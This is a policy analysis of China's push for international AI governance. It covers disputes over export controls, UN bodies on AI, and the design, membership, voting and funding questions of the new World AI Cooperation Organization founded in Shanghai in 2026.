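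In a July 2026 speech reported in Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". The June white paper had made the same complaint about technology generally. It also objected to "small yards with high walls", a play on the Biden administration's promise of a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence". The word "overstretching" implies that some security limits are legitimate, but Xi did not say which.

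China's own principle can also be used to defend the controls. Export controls are national laws, and Washington does not present them as global rules that other countries must adopt. If each state manages its own affairs, the United States may decide what its companies sell. This is a good defence of controls on direct sales from America. It is weaker when a Taiwanese-made chip is already in Singapore and its owner wants to send it to Brazil. It is weaker still when Washington threatens to penalize governments that do not prevent evasion, because American law is then shaping how other states govern their own territory.

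### China's own controls and its need for access

China also restricts exports that other countries need. It has required export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, since 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. It later suspended the ban as part of a trade truce, and that suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). In October 2025 China announced a broader rule on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The rule was clearly long-arm jurisdiction, since it would have required a Chinese license for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. China suspended it within weeks, also as part of a truce with Washington.

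Beijing responds that its controls are lawful, are not bans, and allow approval of applications for civilian use. Its defenders add that it was responding to American pressure, and they are partly supported by the fact that the American chip controls came first. But the October 2025 rule applied to buyers everywhere, including in developing countries that had done nothing to China, and a licensing system still lets one government decide who gets the goods. If China objects to "unilateral coercive measures" as such, the objection has to cover its own controls as well as American ones.

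*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, makes this charge and calls Xi's remark on national security "particularly rich". It also argues that China favors openness because it still depends on others. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, says in the article that China wants foreign models, talent, chips and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". Alexander Evans, a former British official, makes the related point that no country controls the whole chain of AI production.

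This is probably right about motive. But most developing countries depend on foreign technology even more than China does, so a self-interested demand for access can also serve them. Gao's phrase "at this stage" raises a more serious doubt about whether China would still oppose export controls if it made the best chips and others needed them. Its record on rare earths, where it already has that kind of power, suggests it would impose such controls itself.

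Beijing also rejects the idea that one side must lose. According to Ren, the Chinese government considers it harmful to frame AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy. In Ren's own view, cooperation is the best way to widen access to the technology. This position appeals to countries that do not want to choose between suppliers, but it does not address Washington's main worry, which is how the Chinese military would use the same chips.

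### How China talks about AI at the UN

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, of the University of Lodz in Poland, measured how often China ties AI to its complaints about American power. They collected 794 Chinese-language documents containing speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, labeled passages by theme, and counted how often two themes appeared in the same passage.

The researchers found 412 links between AI and another theme. Of these, 165 (40 percent) were to development and 121 were to governance. Only seven were to "hegemony and the West", or eight when mentions of the United States are included. They conclude that China's language about AI remains largely separate from its language about hegemony.

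The gap is less dramatic than it looks because hegemony is a rare theme in all the speeches. The study's text lists 196 passages on hegemony and a table lists 232, with no explanation for the difference, but both figures are under 3 percent of the total. If AI's links to other themes had matched how common each theme was, about ten to twelve would have involved hegemony, only somewhat more than the seven found. AI's link with governance is far more striking, since the same calculation predicts only about 33 such links.

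The speeches also include sharp exceptions, such as Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement in September 2024 that AI should not become a tool for maintaining hegemony. The study covers only the UN, where most of the audience comes from developing countries and China has reason to talk about what AI can do for them. A count based on ministry press briefings, where officials answer questions about chip rules, would probably be quite different.

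## From principle to institutions: the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has tried to put the principle into practice at the UN, where all 193 members have a seat, by sponsoring a resolution on AI and backing two new bodies. In Shanghai, it has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 38 countries had signed up to by November 2026.

### The UN resolution, panel and dialogue

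On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, meaning training, equipment and advice that help countries develop, use and regulate AI themselves. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The resolution is non-binding and covers only non-military AI. It calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a mild version of China's complaint about export controls. The number of co-sponsors shows that many governments want better access to AI, though a non-binding text is easy to support.

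China and Zambia then formed a group of friends at the UN to promote the subject. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organization endorsed both the resolution and the group (GMT8 Press, 2025). Its members also supported the UN's "core role" in decisions about AI, but qualified this support by citing their own priorities and domestic laws.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report each year on AI's capabilities and risks. No more than two may be nationals of the same country. The Dialogue is an annual meeting where every government can speak. Neither can make rules, but both give small states a role that the G7 doesn't.

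The United States opposed the panel, and an American diplomat told the Assembly that it went beyond the UN's mandate. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while China and most American allies voted in favor. The vote is awkward for China, which prefers decisions by consensus, because that procedure would have let the United States block the panel alone.

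American officials also object to international AI governance beyond this panel. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticized international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and told diplomats to counter Chinese influence in them. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

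The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Washington argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. Beijing presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. The session could not settle the dispute because the Assembly set up the Dialogue only for discussion.

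Washington has a reasonable argument against a global regulator, but the UN has not created one. American officials may worry that the panel's findings will later become the basis for rules, as scientific reports have in climate talks. For now, American opposition gives Beijing an easy advantage, because China can support both bodies without accepting any limit on its own companies.

### How WAICO came about

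Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. Officials initially emphasized rules, and Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry expected the organization to begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

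Xi promoted the plan on 1 November 2025 at a summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea, after Trump had left the country. By the following June, officials were "stepping up preparations", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. In its account of the ceremony, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Three days later Xinhua reported its three priorities:

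- Capacity-building, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
- Matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it.
- Support for the UN, including its development goals and the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue.

Guidelines no longer came first. China's 2025 Action Plan similarly shifted its focus from taking part in decisions about AI to receiving the technology, although the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) still has some role in making rules.

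### Who belongs

Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The fullest list is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese technical standards.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 (most populous first) | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 (most populous first) |
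|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
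| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

In November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members but did not name the additional one. Those 38 are about a fifth of the UN's membership, so "global" in the title of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes the organization's ambition rather than its current membership.

By UN estimates for 2025, the original 29 countries have about 3 billion people, or 36 percent of the world's population. The 37 countries in the table have about 40 percent, or about 23 percent without China. SESEC reports a Chinese estimate of nearly half, which looks too high.

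WAICO's 37 members include no G7 or European Union country and no Pacific island state. India, Nigeria and Mexico are also missing, as is Thailand, although its prime minister spoke at the conference where Xi announced the organization. Many members are authoritarian, but Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya are not. Kenya also belongs to the Western-led network of AI testing institutes.

WAICO does better at reaching countries that other groups have left out. Judging by the lists of participants, about 28 of its 37 listed members were among the 118 countries that the UN's advisory body found outside all seven initiatives it examined. This is the best evidence for China's claim that the organization meets a real need. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, made the same case in a November commentary, writing that developing countries are seriously underrepresented and AI governance is fragmented.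 The complaint about underrepresentation is well supported, but a new organization with a fifth of the world's countries could easily add to the fragmentation.

SESEC writes that any state can join WAICO, whereas no country can simply apply to the G7, so absence from WAICO does not mean exclusion. Countries that join later will still have to accept an agreement that others have signed, much like the countries that joined the G7's Friends Group.

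### Where it stood in December 2026

The "founding members" are countries that have signed the agreement, but most governments must also approve a treaty at home before their entry is complete. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Vesti, a Russian state news service.

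WAICO was not yet operating at that point, so it can be judged only on its design. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would push to get it into operation, Xinhua reported. SESEC's account, written after the July signatures, describes WAICO's leadership and governance as unfinished.

### How votes are weighted

SESEC gives the best outline of that design. A Council makes decisions and can create working groups, and a Secretariat carries the decisions out. The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. SESEC does not mention companies or civil organizations as possible observers, which would fit the state-centered reading of China's 2023 initiative.

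Xinhua reported that the agreement covers membership and decision-making procedures, and that members will uphold sovereign equality and consultation. Neither Xinhua nor SESEC explains how the Council votes, how many approvals the agreement needs to enter into force, or how members share the costs. The voting rule matters most for the principle because it would show whether members with equal standing also have equal votes.

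China has accepted quite different voting rules in two development banks it helped to found. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, based in Beijing, votes depend mainly on shares. China holds about 26 percent of the votes, and since the biggest decisions need 75 percent, it can block them alone. In the New Development Bank, based in Shanghai, the five founding BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) hold equal shares, and none has a veto.

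The voting rule would matter a lot in WAICO. China produces roughly two-thirds of the members' combined economic output, so votes weighted by output would give it a majority by itself. If each of the 38 members had one vote, any 20 could outvote the rest, and China's vote would count the same as Lesotho's. Consensus would give every member a veto. One state, one vote would be the most convincing evidence that Beijing means "democratic" literally, and China would give up less influence by accepting it in WAICO than at the UN if the Council's decisions turn out to be advisory.

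### Who pays and hosts

WAICO's headquarters will be in Shanghai. The UN's presence in New York does not make it an American body, but a host country usually has easier contact with an organization's staff, and it controls the visas of visiting delegates. Chinese AI companies will also be close to WAICO when it starts matching suppliers with buyers.

Money could matter more than voting rules. If China pays most of the budget, other members may hesitate to oppose it even if they have equal votes. A cap on each country's share would help, like the UN's 22 percent cap for its regular budget. A cap that low would be hard to apply in WAICO, because most of the members are poor and someone would have to make up the difference.

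Chatham House sees financial restraint in China's global plans, which may leave WAICO with a small budget. That would limit what it can do for its members but also make them less dependent on Beijing. Chinese officials could fairly reply that policy exchanges and help with existing open models cost far less than building data centers.

### Whether its decisions bind

Xinhua describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation. Joining it does not stop countries from working with others, and it will not place "unnecessary" constraints on their development of AI. The word "unnecessary" leaves some room for necessary constraints, but nothing in the official accounts suggests that the Council could order a member to stop a project or open a laboratory to inspectors.

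This makes membership safe for governments that guard their sovereignty, which probably helps explain the quick response. It also makes WAICO poorly suited to dealing with the most serious risks, because a member whose company released a dangerous model would face, at most, criticism from other members.

Voluntary standards can still shape what countries do. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonizing technical standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main functions. If the Council recommended a standard for AI systems in hospitals, based on one that Chinese companies already meet, no member would have to adopt it. But if China's suppliers, trainers and advisers all used it, a health ministry in Togo would have little reason to pay for something else.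 SESEC asks, without answering, whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards.

Basu, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, criticizes WAICO for leaving its functions undefined. The lists from RCC and Xinhua partly address this by identifying fields of work, but they do not specify what the Council may decide in each field or what happens when a member disagrees. Vague functions are common in new organizations and let members work out the details together. They also tend to favor the member with the most staff and a plan ready, which in WAICO is almost certainly China.

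### A new organization beside the UN

China's support for the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance makes it harder for China to justify a separate body such as the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese news outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

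Beijing can point to the approval of UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing and, according to Xinhua, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Guterres also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". That is a good argument for including developing countries, but a stronger one for working through the UN, where they already have seats. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, predicted that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, but his government had signed the agreement the day before, so his praise is little evidence of support beyond the founding members.

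There is also a practical case for a separate body. The UN panel studies AI and the Dialogue discusses it, but neither trains engineers or finds suppliers. A group of willing countries can start that work without waiting for the United States, and many organizations cooperate with the UN from outside its system. On this view, WAICO supplements the UN, as its third priority commits it to do.

That defence works for training and technical help, but it is less persuasive for standards and common rules, because 38 countries would be making decisions that affect the other 155. If WAICO's members agreed on standards first and then presented them at the UN as the view of the Global South, India and Nigeria could make the same complaint about WAICO that China makes about the G7. Beijing could reduce the problem by having WAICO submit its proposals to the Dialogue while they are still drafts. Xinhua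 reported that members will discuss cooperation with the UN, so the terms of that cooperation were still open in July.

### The pledge of 5,000 training places

At the conference in Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years, or 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has 134 members, so an equal division would give each seven or eight places a year.

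An equal share of the training places would give each country about 37 over five years. That would make almost no difference in Ethiopia, which has about 135 million people, but in Dominica, which has fewer than 70,000, it would probably be enough to train every official who works on AI. The value also depends on the courses, because a week of lectures counts as one place, just as a year of study might.

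In addition to Xi's pledge, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* reports plans for AI application centers with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and for an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. It puts total downloads of Chinese open-source models at more than 10 billion. The figure does not show how many were in developing countries, but free models probably do more to widen access to AI than the training places can.

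Xi made these offers on China's behalf, so China will decide which countries receive places and what the courses teach unless it hands the program to WAICO. Letting the Council make those decisions would be a fairly easy way to give the recipient countries a say.
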